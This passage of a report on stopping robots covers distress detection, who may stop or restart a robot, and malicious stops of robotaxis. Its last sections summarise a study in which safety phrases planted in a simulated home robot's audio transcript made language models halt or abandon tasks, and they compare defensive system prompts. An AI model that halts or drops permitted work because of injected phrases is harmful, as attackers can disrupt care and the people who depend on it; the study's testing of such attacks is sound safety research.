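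In *Cross-cultural recognition of basic emotions through nonverbal emotional vocalizations*, Western participants and people from remote Namibian villages recognised each other's sounds of fear. Cosme, Tavares and colleagues (2021), in *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition*, found that students in Guinea-Bissau recognised emotions in Portuguese sounds less accurately than Portuguese students did, although both groups spoke Portuguese and had similar education. They also describe a study in which Himba listeners from Namibia, asked to name the emotion in their own words, recognised only amusement better than chance. People probably share some ability to hear fear in a stranger's voice, but a detector trained on recordings from one country should still be tested in others.

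### People who do not scream

Some people in distress make little noise. *Vocal display rules in everyday life* found that people consider screams among the least appropriate sounds to make, so someone who is uneasy about a robot in a quiet hospital corridor may hold back a scream. *Humans need auditory experience to produce typical volitional nonverbal vocalizations* found that deaf adults' deliberate sounds of pain and aggression differ from those of hearing people and are harder for listeners to interpret. A detector trained only on hearing people's sounds might miss those of deaf people.

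Even professionals find pain harder to recognise in people with dementia. The review *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* links pain to calling out and repeated requests for help, but also to quietness. In *Reducing Barriers for Best Practice in People Living with Dementia*, Brazilian and Dutch professionals agreed that groaning and guarding (protecting a sore part of the body) point specifically to pain, but disagreed about shouting. A care robot that relied on loud sounds would miss pain in some of the patients least able to give it a command.

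### The dancer who drew in both arms

Distress can become visible before anyone gives a command, as it did in a dance workshop described in *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025). Professional dancers, some with disabilities, improvised with two connected robot arms, one of which could copy the other's movements or replay a recording. A team member stood by each robot with a red emergency stop button.

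On 6 February 2024, someone replayed a recording on the wrong robot arm. The two arms were identical but stood in different surroundings, so a movement that was safe for one could be dangerous for the other. A dancer was leaning back on cushions with their prostheses off, watching what they took to be a test. Twenty seconds into the video, the dancer drew in both arms and glanced at the person operating the emergency stop button. The person at the control computer made a concerned noise and stood up. Seven seconds later, the robot arm changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs. The operator pressed the button at 29 seconds, when the robot arm was close to the dancer's left thigh, and it stopped with a loud clunk.

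Nobody spoke during the nine seconds between the dancer's movement and the button press. If the robot had slowed to a quarter of its speed when the dancer moved, it would have travelled only as far in those nine seconds as it normally does in a little over two. The operator would have had more time to stop it, and the dancer would have had more time to escape, which the cushions may have made harder.

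This is one incident, and Benford and colleagues interpreted the arm movement after they knew how the episode had ended. In another dance from the same workshop, a dancer deliberately turned their back on a moving arm and quickly ducked when it touched them. The button operator grimaced and tensed her shoulders, with her hand over the button, but didn't press it. The dancer later called it one of the nicest moments they'd had with the robot. A detector that responded to ducking, or to the operator's face, would have wrongly ended the dance.

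Reactions are also hard to interpret when the robot is harmless. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as forgetting the cup. People laughed at 35% of its errors, but they also laughed in 33% of interactions when it wasn't making one. Groups produced more of these irrelevant signals than individuals did. The mistakes endangered nobody, so the study provides little evidence about fear, but it suggests that a robot in a busy place would detect many strong reactions to things other than itself.

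### How well detectors work

In *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection*, Sharma, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) tested a phone app that listens for screams and crying. The app cuts sound into two-second pieces. One classifier separates distress from normal speech, and another checks whether the sound might instead come from traffic, machines, a television or a crowd.

The app detected 96% of the distress sounds in clean recordings. With a similar rate of false detections, it detected 79% when the distress sound was 100 times as powerful as the background and 51% when it was 10 times as powerful. The phones dated from 2011 to 2013, so a modern detector might do better. About 93% of the distress recordings came from women, so the app's accuracy on men's screams is uncertain.

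Ten volunteers also recorded 182 hours of daily life, which included no real screams. The app raised 2,180 false alarms, or about 12 an hour. Sharma and colleagues reduced this to one every 3.3 hours by treating alarms that followed each other within an hour as a single event. Grouping alarms this way works for an app that alerts friends, but it would be dangerous for a robot, which might ignore a real scream because a television had set off the detector half an hour earlier.

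Many other tests give no false-alarm rate per hour. *Real-Time Scream Detection and Position Estimation for Worker Safety in Construction Sites* (2024), for example, used 6,621 recordings, of which 37% were screams. If a detector caught 95% of these screams and wrongly flagged 5% of the other clips, about 92% of its alarms would be real. But in 1,000 hours of sound with hardly any screams, or about 560,000 clips of the same average length, it would raise about 28,000 false alarms.

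Fall detectors have similar problems. *A Comparative Overview of Technological Advances in Fall Detection Systems* cites a detection rate of 99% in controlled tests but calls false alarms a critical limitation in real use. *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection* reports two false alarms in 80 scripted everyday movements, both from people lying down quickly on purpose. It gives no hourly false-alarm rate because nobody was monitored continuously.

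Kamo and colleagues monitored people continuously for 6,272 hours in a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions. Their detector caught 39 of 74 real falls, or 53%, and raised a false alarm about once every 133 hours. Staff reports recorded only 28% of the falls. After an update, the detector caught 68%, although this figure is based on 34 falls.

Neither Sharma's team nor Kamo's connected its detector to a robot. *Emotions Beyond Words* (2023) describes scream detectors as tools for monitoring homes and nursing homes, and mentions their use in women's toilets on the Seoul metro. No published test seems to have used a distress detector to stop a robot. The nearest equivalent is the coffee robot, which pauses when a camera detects a hand in its workspace, whether or not the person is afraid.

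### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a robot's distress detector catches 95% of real events and raises one false alarm every 10 hours. If there is one real event per 1,000 hours, then in that time the detector raises on average:

1 × 0.95 = 0.95 real alarms

1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 false alarms

The share of alarms that are real is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 100), or about 0.9%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the designer would have to cut false alarms to about one every 1,050 hours.

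As with spoken stop words, the share depends heavily on how often real events happen:

| Detector and setting | Real events | Detected | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | One per 1,000 hours | 95% | One per 10 hours | 0.9% |
| Phone app (Sharma and colleagues), alarms grouped | One per 1,000 hours, assumed | 96% | One per 3.3 hours | 0.3% |
| Fall detector in the care home (Kamo and colleagues) | One per 85 hours | 53% | One per 133 hours | 45% |
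| Same fall detector where falls are rarer | One per 1,000 hours, assumed | 53% | One per 133 hours | 7% |

The fall detector did well partly because the researchers chose residents who had fallen in the past year. In a factory where serious accidents are rare, most of its alarms would be false.

A robot can reduce unnecessary halts by responding to alarms only when it is within reach of a person. Suppose that it is within reach for 1% of its working time, that all the real events happen then, and that false alarms are spread evenly. Halts for false alarms would fall from 100 to 1 per 1,000 hours, and nearly half of all halts would be justified. However, the robot has to detect when someone is within reach. The Cruise car had lost track of the woman underneath it, so a rule like this could have made it ignore her screams.

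The time lost to false alarms also depends on how the robot responds. If it slows down for 10 seconds at each of the 100 false alarms, it loses less than 17 minutes of full-speed work in 1,000 hours. If each alarm causes a stop that takes three minutes to reset, it loses five hours. A 1% chance that someone is in danger can easily justify the slowdown, but whether it justifies a full stop depends on the harm the stop would prevent and the problems it would cause.

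### Four difficult cases

When a child squeals near a delivery robot, the robot probably can't tell from the sound alone whether the child is playing or frightened. Engelberg and colleagues suggest that children's play screams may resemble frightened ones because play lets parents learn what their child's scream sounds like. Slowing down is sensible either way, because a squealing child is often running. In a playground, where Sharma and colleagues expect their app to give false alarms "with certainty", the robot should move slowly all the time.

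A patient may groan while a physiotherapy robot bends their stiff knee. Some pain may be necessary, and a robot that halted at every groan might never finish the exercise, but ignoring pain could injure the patient. The therapist can set limits on force and angle beforehand. When the patient groans, the robot can hold the knee still or ease it back a few degrees, then ask whether to go on. A sudden scream, or a sharp rise in the force on the leg, should end the movement. The patient also needs a button or a stop word, because only they know when the pain has become too much.

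The phone app can't distinguish a scream on television from a real one. It raised nearly 1,200 false alarms in 13.5 hours for one volunteer, mostly because of music and television. A robot with several microphones could estimate where a sound came from and check with its camera whether a person was there. It shouldn't ignore every sound from the direction of a television, though, because people tend to sit in front of televisions.

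Suppose an old man falls in the kitchen and cries out while a care robot is in the next room. If the robot treats the cry as a stop signal and latches, it can't come to him and perhaps can't bring him a phone. The robot should call for help, then approach slowly and stop before reaching him. If he instead cries out because he is slipping while the robot supports his weight, letting go or going limp would be the worst response. The robot should hold him and lower him to a seat, as a designer would plan for a patient lift's stop.

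### Matching the response to the signal

These cases call for several responses, which a robot can combine or use one after another:

| Response | When it fits | When it is wrong or insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The sign is weak or ambiguous, such as drawn-in arms or a squeal nearby | The robot is already pressing on someone |
| Back off | A person leans away or pushes, and the way back is clear | Someone may be caught in or under the robot |
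| Ask | The robot is holding still or keeping its distance, and the person can answer | Harm could come before the answer |
| Halt | Someone screams within reach of the moving parts, or force rises suddenly | The robot is carrying someone and has no safe way to hold or lower them |
| Call someone | A person has fallen, doesn't answer or is still in distress after the robot has halted | The robot is still moving towards them |

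When a hand enters the coffee robot's workspace, the robot pauses and a loudspeaker tells the person to move the hand away. The robot resumes once the hand is gone. Resuming automatically is reasonable when someone was reaching for a cup, but it would be risky after a scream, because the person may have collapsed out of the camera's view.

Benford and colleagues suggest that before robots freeze, they should have "soft boundaries", such as growing resistance in the joints. Their dancers often made the robot arms lock by moving them too fast, and couldn't learn exactly where the limit was by talking it through or wiggling the arm. A gradual response would also be less likely to startle someone than an abrupt halt with a loud clunk.

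Asking takes the most care, because people in severe pain may be unable to answer. The robot should slow down or hold still before it asks. If the person doesn't answer within a few seconds, it should call someone and not continue. If the person says "stop" at any point, the robot should skip the remaining steps and halt.

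## Who may stop a robot, and who may restart it

The person who says "stop" is not always the person in danger. When a robot is lifting a patient, the command may come from the patient, a nurse, a visitor or a technician watching by video. The robot's designer has to decide beforehand whose command will stop it and who can restart it.

### Five people who could hold the right to stop

The owner has an obvious claim to stop the robot, because it is their property and they may have to pay for the damage it does. But owners are often elsewhere when a robot needs to be stopped. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes a kitchen where an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child, who has no account and therefore no permission to intervene.

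If the designer has already made a robot's stop safe, as ISO requires of an emergency stop, people can trigger it without a trained operator's knowledge of what a sudden halt will do to the load and to the robot's balance. In California's oil refineries, by contrast, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the authority to order one lies with the qualified operator in charge of the unit, because an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Near a robot, someone could be injured before they persuaded the operator to stop it.

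The person a robot is touching has a strong claim to stop it, because it is their body and they feel pressure and pain before anyone else can notice. However, they may not understand what stopping will do. A patient who says "stop" while being lifted from bed to chair may expect to be on solid ground, but stopping could leave them suspended in the air.

One reason to let bystanders stop a robot is that they can see things the robot and its operator can't. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives fairness as another reason, since workers near an industrial robot can't consent to a risk, or override it, in the way its operator can. A right to stop the robot would give them some of that control. The usual objection is that strangers will stop robots for mischief, but they may also fail to stop them when they should. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston caught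 a man who had fallen, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez reports that passengers went by for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes.

A remote supervisor can halt a robot when nobody beside it can speak, but only while the connection works and the cameras show the problem. In *AVD*, Chandra, Thareja and George (2026) describe a remotely driven wheelchair that gives its emergency button the highest priority, followed by the obstacle sensors, the occupant's joystick and, last, the remote operator. Moving the joystick immediately overrides the operator's commands, so the operator cannot drive the occupant somewhere against their will. But the ranking includes no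 separate remote stop, so if a blind occupant steers towards a staircase that the sensors have missed, the operator may see it and be unable to halt the chair.

The wheelchair needs a ranking of the people who command it because one may say "go left" while another says "go right". Stop commands never contradict each other, so a designer can let all five people stop the robot and rank them only for commands that move it.

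### The crane rule

A US construction rule, 29 CFR 1926.1417(y), already requires crane operators to obey any signal to stop, "irrespective of who gives it" (OSHA, 2012). The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Operation* (2024) has the same text, but OSHA's own web copy of *Operation* has a sentence from a neighbouring section in its place, apparently by mistake. That neighbouring section requires anyone who becomes aware of a safety problem to give the stop signal or emergency stop signal.

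OSHA's reason, given in the Federal Register (2008), is that anyone on a worksite may notice a hazard that the operator can't see or doesn't recognise, and that only an immediate stop can avert. Only one person at a time may give the crane operator any other signal, because the operator has to know whose directions to follow.

Canada had a slightly narrower rule for motorised handling equipment. A version of the *Canada Occupational Health and Safety Regulations* (2006) that applied until June 2021 required operators to obey an emergency stop signal from anyone to whom the employer had granted access. Operators also had to treat any signal they didn't understand as a stop signal.

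The crane rule depends on conditions that construction sites usually meet and that streets and homes often don't:

| Construction site | Street | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Most people present work there and can learn the signals | Passers-by have no training | Family and carers can learn them, but visitors haven't |
| A person at the controls interprets the signal | Software interprets it | Software interprets it |
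| Colleagues can identify someone who stops the crane as a joke | A stranger can walk away | Most people know each other, but some are small children |
| The crane can usually hold its load for a while | The robot may block traffic | The robot may leave a patient hanging |
| A qualified person can come and decide whether to resume | The nearest one may be an hour away | There may be only the user |

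OSHA's reason for the rule applies equally on a street, where a passer-by might have seen the woman under the Cruise robotaxi. Most of the missing conditions concern what happens after the stop, so they are more a reason to plan how the robot waits and who comes to it than a reason to ignore the passer-by.

A designer could instead treat a stranger's "stop" as a message to a human supervisor. Similarly, when a passenger pulls the alarm on a British train between stations, the driver decides whether to halt there or carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This depends on passengers knowing that someone has received the alarm. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm but saw little or no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. A robot that forwards a "stop" should at least slow down and answer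 at once. If it is close enough to hurt someone, it should halt without waiting for the supervisor.

### Withdrawing consent to being touched

A person may tell a washing robot to stop even when nothing has gone wrong. The water may be warm and the robot may be pressing gently, but if the person no longer wants it to touch them, that is enough reason to stop.

In *Ciarlariello et al. v. Schacter et al* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada held that when a patient withdraws consent during a medical procedure, the doctors must stop unless stopping would seriously endanger the patient. In machine safety, danger is the reason for stopping, but under this rule the patient doesn't have to prove danger or anything else to make the doctors stop.

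The court also said that before continuing, doctors must tell the patient what the patient would want to know about significant risks of going on and any important change since the first consent. A robot that resumes the bath after ten seconds, or that asks "OK?" and treats silence as agreement, falls far short of this standard.

Consent to touch can also be partial. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), people rated how comfortable they would be with a robot touching each of 37 regions of the body for practical help, in an emergency or to show sympathy. Eight participants without visible mobility limitations then took part in a bed-bathing trial. They gave feedback when the robot exceeded a force threshold, and it adjusted its movement and continued. Someone who says "stop" during a bath may only want the robot to avoid a sore shoulder. The robot should halt first, then offer to continue without touching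 that area.

A form signed on admission to a care home doesn't settle the question of consent. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research showing that consent around robots also involves touch and closeness, which standard consent models leave out. The paper describes an "illusion of informed consent" in factories, where workers may formally agree to share a space with robots without understanding what this involves.

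The hardest cases involve people who can't weigh up the decision. Participants in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a study of caregivers' views, thought robots were acceptable only if people were informed and free to refuse, and worried about how to obtain such consent from psychiatric patients. But someone who can't give valid consent to a course of care can still object to a hand on their arm. A robot should stop when they object, and people should decide whether the care is necessary.

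### When people disagree

If a patient with dementia says "stop" during a lift and the nurse says "continue", the robot should stop lifting and begin the slow descent its designer planned for this case. It should not obey "continue", because that is a command to move and the robot can't tell whether the nurse has a good reason or is in a hurry. The nurse should still be able to choose where the lift ends. If the patient is already just above the chair, lowering them into it is better than carrying them back across the room, because it is the quickest way to end the contact.

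Once the patient is down, the nurse can find out what was wrong and ask again about the lift. A patient who objects to every lift may end up staying in bed, which is also harmful. The nurse might then lift the patient with a colleague's help, or decide with the family and a doctor that the robot is necessary. None of them should override the patient's objection while the robot is still holding the patient in the air.

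Xiao and Cossovich note that a wheelchair's microphone picks up caregivers' speech as easily as the user's. For ordinary requests, their language model is supposed to ignore remarks meant for somebody else. It handled 55 of 60 test phrases correctly, including some remarks of this kind, although one researcher spoke all of them. The stop detector makes no such check, so it would probably halt the arm if a caregiver said "stop worrying" to someone on the phone. It is sensible to check only ordinary requests, because an unnecessary halt delays the user by a few seconds, whereas an unintended request could send the arm towards their face.

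If a child tells a robot carrying medicine along a hospital corridor to stop, the robot should obey, because the child may have seen another child's fingers in its wheels. The robot should also tell the ward where it is and what it is carrying, so that a nurse can check the area around it and restart it, or collect the medicine. If a two-minute delay would endanger a patient, the hospital should have a person carry the medicine instead of a robot.

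**One worker screams while another shouts "Up! Lift it up!"** The second worker may be trying to free the first, or may not have noticed that anything is wrong. The crane rule would favour stopping, and a robot within reach of the person screaming should stop. Lifting may be right, but someone who can see the trapped worker should do it with a hand control. If the robot is supporting the worker's weight, it should keep doing so.

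### Why restarting needs more care

A wrong stop usually wastes some time, and someone can undo it by restarting the robot. A wrong restart can crush someone's hand, so a slow restart procedure is justified. If one unchecked restart in 1,000 would injure somebody and a 30-second check would prevent it, the checks would take about eight hours of the robot's time for each injury prevented.

In Chandra and colleagues' wheelchair design, sensors may halt the chair, apply the brake and alert the remote operator, but they may never start, resume or steer it. If the connection drops, the drive goes to neutral after half a second and the brake engages a second later. When the connection returns, the chair stays still until the operator opens a new session, releases a hold-to-run control and grips it again. If the release were not required, an operator who had kept holding the control could set the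 chair moving as soon as the connection returned. Most of this is still a specification, and the prototype is a small test vehicle that carries nobody.

A robot should be able to refuse even an authorised restart. In *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a study of remotely assisted cars, an operator may allow a car to cross a continuous lane line to get around an animal, but the car should not comply if the operator directs it into a wall.

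### Who clears a stop, and what they check

OSHA's crane rules make it easier to stop work than to resume it. An operator may refuse to handle a load because of any safety concern held in good faith. OSHA (2010) declined to limit this to suspected violations of the crane rules, as some employers wanted, partly because an operator who was unsure whether a rule applied might hesitate to refuse. After a refusal, work may resume only once a "qualified person", someone with proven expertise in the problem, finds that there was no hazard or that the hazard has been removed.

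The Federal Register illustrates this with a steel cylinder that a crane is about to lift upright. The operator sees that the rigging is attached below the middle, fears that the cylinder will flip over, and stops. An expert finds that the cylinder's wall is much thicker near the base, so the centre of gravity is lower than it looks and the rigging may be safe. The operator was right to stop, because nobody could have known this from the cab.

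One critic warned that employers would press the qualified person to approve the lift. OSHA shared the concern but knew of no further rule that would prevent such pressure. A warehouse supervisor with a late shipment would be similarly tempted to press for a robot's restart. Perez examined 40 governance instruments for AI systems in general and found none that fully specified when a stopped system may resume.

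The person who clears a robot's stop should be able to see everything it can reach, which normally means standing beside it. Crane operators must verify before starting the engine that the controls are in the right position and that everybody is in the clear. For a robot, the person should also:

- find whoever gave the stop, if possible, and ask why
- look under and behind the robot, and at what it is holding
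- cancel any instructions still waiting in its software
- know what its first movement will be

Perez notes that after an AI agent is halted, the tasks it has already scheduled and the commands it has already sent remain. These are easy to forget, so a robot could pass an inspection and then, once restarted, carry out the movement that made someone shout.

If the stop ended an unwanted touch, the person being touched, or someone entitled to decide for them, must agree before the robot touches them again. A technician can establish that the robot is safe, but can't approve further touching on that basis alone.

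Resuming on a single spoken word, as the arm built by Sangchai and colleagues does on "okay", skips all these checks. The speaker may be in another room or answering a different question. Mishearing another word as "okay" is also more serious than mishearing one as "stop", because it sets the robot moving. If the reset button is on the robot, somebody has to come close enough to look, and a separate start command gives them a second chance to notice a problem.

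Someone who can't use their hands to press a restart button might have to wait hours for a carer. A light arm on a wheelchair could instead say what it is about to do, then wait for the user to operate a head switch and repeat the action aloud, for example "continue to the cup". The user can usually see the arm, unlike a person in the next room.

### Freeing someone who is trapped

A trapped person may need the robot to move before anyone can clear the stop. Rescuers shouldn't restart the interrupted task to free the person, because the robot's next movement may tighten its grip. If the robot has a manual release, they should support the arm and any load, then open the gripper or free the joint by hand. Otherwise, someone who can see the trapped person should slowly move one joint at a time, using a control that stops the robot when they let go. The trapped person can say which direction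 hurts less. A colleague should stay at the emergency stop button throughout.

Cutting a machine's power can make it more dangerous. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked train's locomotive and shut off the engine, following the railway's instructions. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, and the driver had set too few hand brakes to hold the train alone. The train rolled into Lac-Mégantic, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. Firefighters called to a home are also unlikely to know what holds up a robot's arm. A label on the robot should list which parts drop and which stay clamped when the power goes off.

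### Recognising voices and listening all the time

Speaker identification, software that recognises people by their voices, could limit restarts and other movement commands to people whose voices are registered. A child could then stop the medicine robot but not send it off again, and an unknown voice on television couldn't set a robot moving.

If the same software screened stop commands, it would block the people who most need to stop the robot. A visitor, a paramedic or a new night nurse would have no voice sample on file. The robot's user might sound different when screaming, whispering or ill, and people with slurred speech would probably be rejected more often than others. Recognising a voice also establishes only who is speaking, not whether they can see that it is safe to restart. The owner may be shouting "continue" from the kitchen, unable to see the hand in the gripper.

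The robot would also have to store voice samples, which are sensitive. Perez reports that in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete facial data it had created without users' clear consent, along with the models built from that data. A care home that collected residents' voice samples without proper consent might face a similar order.

Even if it doesn't identify speakers, a robot that responds to a spoken "stop" has to listen constantly, including while its user talks to a doctor or undresses. Visitors may not know that it is listening. The usual answer is to run the detector on the robot, as VoiceGuard does, and discard the sound within seconds. This works well for the stop command, which needs no recording or internet connection.

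After the wake phrase, VoiceGuard streams sound, which may include a caregiver talking in the background, to an online language model and logs a transcript of each request. A care home could keep the stop detector separate from these requests by giving it its own microphone, with no network connection, and adding a switch that turns off only the microphone used for requests.

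## False and malicious stops

If anyone may stop a robot, some stops will be mistakes and others will be deliberate misuse. A television, a remark about the bus stop or a sleeve that catches on a button can cause an accidental stop. People also stop robots as a prank or for their own convenience. Saboteurs do it to keep the machine idle, perhaps as a protest or to hurt its owner's business. The most dangerous misuse is stopping a machine to trap or rob someone who depends on its movement, such as a robotaxi passenger.

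Stops triggered by accident, as a prank or as sabotage mostly cause delays, provided the robot stops in a safe state. But stopping a driverless car can endanger a passenger trapped inside, even when it is safe for people outside.

### Trapped in a robotaxi

A stranger can already stop a robotaxi without speaking, just by standing close to it. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo robotaxi, tried to lift it and shouted that he wanted to kill the three passengers. According to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, Waymo told the passengers by phone that it would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby. The software also prevents riders from driving the car themselves. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, and he moved far enough away for the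 car to leave.

On 9 May 2026, two men attacked another Waymo in San Francisco while a passenger, Sherman Watson, was inside. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026) records that the car reportedly stayed still after one man grabbed the bumper, and that remote support declined Watson's request to move it. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Watson spent about ten minutes inside, unable to sound the horn, while the attackers shattered the windscreen.

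Other people have used the halt to pressure a passenger. In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. Waymo told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that such situations were "exceedingly rare" and that it provided about 100,000 rides a week. In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded a car, banged on its windows and told the passenger to open up. They gave up after about five minutes. According to The Star, the passenger said he had felt safe, partly because a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Locked doors offer some protection, but one of the January passengers was sure the attacker would have broken a window if he had kept hammering on the same one.

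Some people interfere with robotaxis as a nuisance, and others do it in protest. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) reports that in September 2025 men climbed onto a Waymo while a crowd cheered, and that at one point three of the cars were stalled. In 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel ran a campaign to disable robotaxis while California's regulator was deciding whether to let them operate more widely. The group told participants to make sure the car was empty (Fortune, 2023). *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* (Pena, 2024), however, reports that a man tried to block a car's sensors while a couple was inside.

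It is hard to say how often any of this happens. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on passenger safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, point out that the self-driving car industry measures crashes but has no shared way to name and count harms like these. They also describe a case that affected people outside the car, in which a stopped Waymo held up an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting until a police officer climbed in and moved the car.

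Letting a car drive away from an attacker risks injuring a bystander, because the person holding the bumper may be a pedestrian whose coat is caught. The Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman because its software had lost track of her. Waymo's cars stay still in this situation, which protects the person outside but leaves the passengers exposed if that person is an attacker.

A remote operator who can see the camera images and talk to the passengers could make better decisions than a fixed rule would produce. If the way is clear and nobody is touching the car, the operator could let it drive away at walking pace. If someone is holding on, the operator could sound the horn, warn the person over a loudspeaker and call the police. This wouldn't have freed Watson while a man was holding the bumper, but it might have shortened the attack.

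A spoken stop would make such attacks easier, because the attacker would not have to step in front of a moving car. But it would also have let a passer-by warn the Cruise car. A vehicle carrying passengers could therefore stop at once, while a remote operator immediately checks whether anyone is hurt and whether the passengers are under threat.

### False alarms on trains

Trains have long had alarms that any passenger can use, and railways count how often passengers misuse them. One railway division in the Indian state of Kerala recorded 614 pulls of the alarm chain from January to October 2023. Onmanorama (2024) reports that officials considered 168 of them (about 27%) genuine and 446 not. The genuine share is far higher than the roughly 1% in the earlier example of a distress detector, probably because a passenger normally has some reason to pull the chain.

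The delays totaled 11 hours and 48 minutes, a little over a minute per pull and about four minutes per genuine emergency. The railway can tolerate delays this short, even though passengers misuse the alarm three times out of four.

False alarms on British trains last longer. Rail Business Daily reported that 176 wrongful activations on South Western Railway in six months caused 1,825 minutes of delay and nine cancellations. The average delay was about ten minutes, because the guard has to walk through the stationary train to find out what happened, and other trains may have to wait behind it. If a robot's stop takes ten minutes to clear instead of one, each false stop causes ten times as much downtime with the same detector.

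People misuse train alarms for various reasons. In India, some pull the alarm chain because they are late or want to get off between scheduled stops, according to The Patriot's *Over 5,100 people held for misuse of alarm chain in Delhi Divison*. Greater Anglia, a railway in eastern England, classed most of its 89 activations between April and September 2021 as malicious, but 13% came from customers who wanted help (East Anglian Daily Times). Dorset View (2022) mentions a passenger who delayed a train by 17 minutes by setting off the alarm over an unattended bag. The passenger meant well, and the bag might have been dangerous in another case.

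When delays from train emergency alarms rose across Britain, a rail industry representative asked passengers to "use common sense". Another commentator told the BBC that the industry should explain better what the alarms are for (*Train emergency alarm delays rise as more passengers call for help*). A separate help button would probably prevent some of the stops caused by these alarms. On a robot, it could call a member of staff without halting the machine.

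### Stop switches in lifts

Lift rules in Florida restrict who can use a stop. The Florida Administrative Code's *Emergency Stop Switches and In-Car Stop Switches* allows an emergency stop switch in the car of a passenger lift with solid walls only if the lift dates from before 14 May 1979. In newer lifts of this type, the stop switch must require a key or sit behind a locked cover. Passenger lifts with perforated walls must still have an emergency stop switch.

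The rule gives no reason for the difference, but one plausible motive is that an attacker could use an open switch to hold a victim between floors. The *safety tips* from the Franklin County Sheriff's Office in Ohio advise anyone attacked in a lift to press the alarm and as many floor buttons as possible, but not the stop button. This confirms that a stop can help an attacker, but it doesn't show that legislators had attackers in mind.

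The exception for perforated walls makes sense because a passenger could reach through an opening and catch a finger or clothing on the shaft as the car moves, and would need to stop the lift at once. In a closed car, a stop mainly strands the people inside. By the same reasoning, a robot should keep a stop that anyone can use if its movement can injure someone, which includes nearly every robot that touches people or moves among them.

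### Safety phrases and a simulated home robot

An alarm chain works regardless of why someone pulls it. If a robot's language model decides whether to halt, a false stop also depends on how the model interprets the words. In April 2026, Steinberg and Gal of the University of Haifa tested this with a simulated home robot and four models that process images and text: Google's Gemini-3-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B.

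At each decision, the model received a computer-generated picture of a room, the conversation so far, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, and a transcript of what the robot's microphone had supposedly picked up. The researchers added a short safety phrase to this transcript, choosing from 15 in English and Chinese. The model then chose one of 25 actions, including picking something up, stopping, alerting a person and acknowledging a message.

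They repeated the test with seven system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. One was an ordinary household prompt with no defence, and the other six told the model to treat spoken warnings with various kinds of caution. The table gives averages across the four models for the five phrases that caused the most halts. "Any disruption" also includes needless alerts and acknowledgements that replaced the task.

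| Instruction in the prompt | Robot halted | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on a registered voice | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Compare the warning with the camera image | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Be cautious and alert someone, but don't halt | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Treat all sound as unreliable | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Wait for three consistent signals within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% |

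Undefended models halted in fewer than 0.5% of trials without a safety phrase, so the phrases clearly caused the halts. The two most effective prompts prevented most of these halts, but the robot still lost time in about two in five trials.

The averages combine very different results from different models. When prompted to distrust sound, Gemini was disrupted in 5% of trials and Qwen in 98%. Qwen rarely halted. It usually used its turn to reply that it had noted the warning and would carry on, instead of continuing the task. It often did this even without an added phrase. Steinberg and Gal report that the phrases increased Qwen's disruption rate by 31.5 percentage points, which implies a rate of 66.5% without them. Elsewhere they give Qwen's highest rate without the phrases as 59.8%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

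The disruption counted in the table includes some good behaviour. A robot that slows down and alerts someone after an unconfirmed warning is following the cautious prompt, and in a home with a frail resident the precaution may be worth a short delay.

### The cost of distrusting sound

The prompt that told models to distrust sound also made them ignore most real hazards. All four models responded to fewer than 7% of these hazards, and GPT-5-Nano responded to only 0.6%. GPT-5-Nano also resisted false warnings best under this prompt, halting in 1.7% of trials. Real and fake warnings can produce identical transcripts, so an instruction to disregard one also applies to the other.

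In their experiment, Steinberg and Gal found no prompt that preserved both the robot's work and its response to hazards. Waiting for three signals would be a poor compromise, because someone with a hand in the gripper would have to shout three times.

Removing a model's safety training didn't reduce the halts either. Across all phrases and prompts, a version of Qwen without this training halted in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the original. The researchers conclude that the halts come mainly from the model's general tendency to follow instructions. They tested only one modified model, so this may not be true of the others.

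The problem also persisted in four-turn conversations. Without a defence, Qwen halted in 87.0% of the turns that contained a safety phrase, and GPT-5-Nano in 24.2%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that a model's earlier remarks about safety make it more likely to halt later. But Qwen also halted in 84% of single decisions with the five strongest phrases, so it isn't clear how much the conversation raised the rate.

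### Wording, language and repetition

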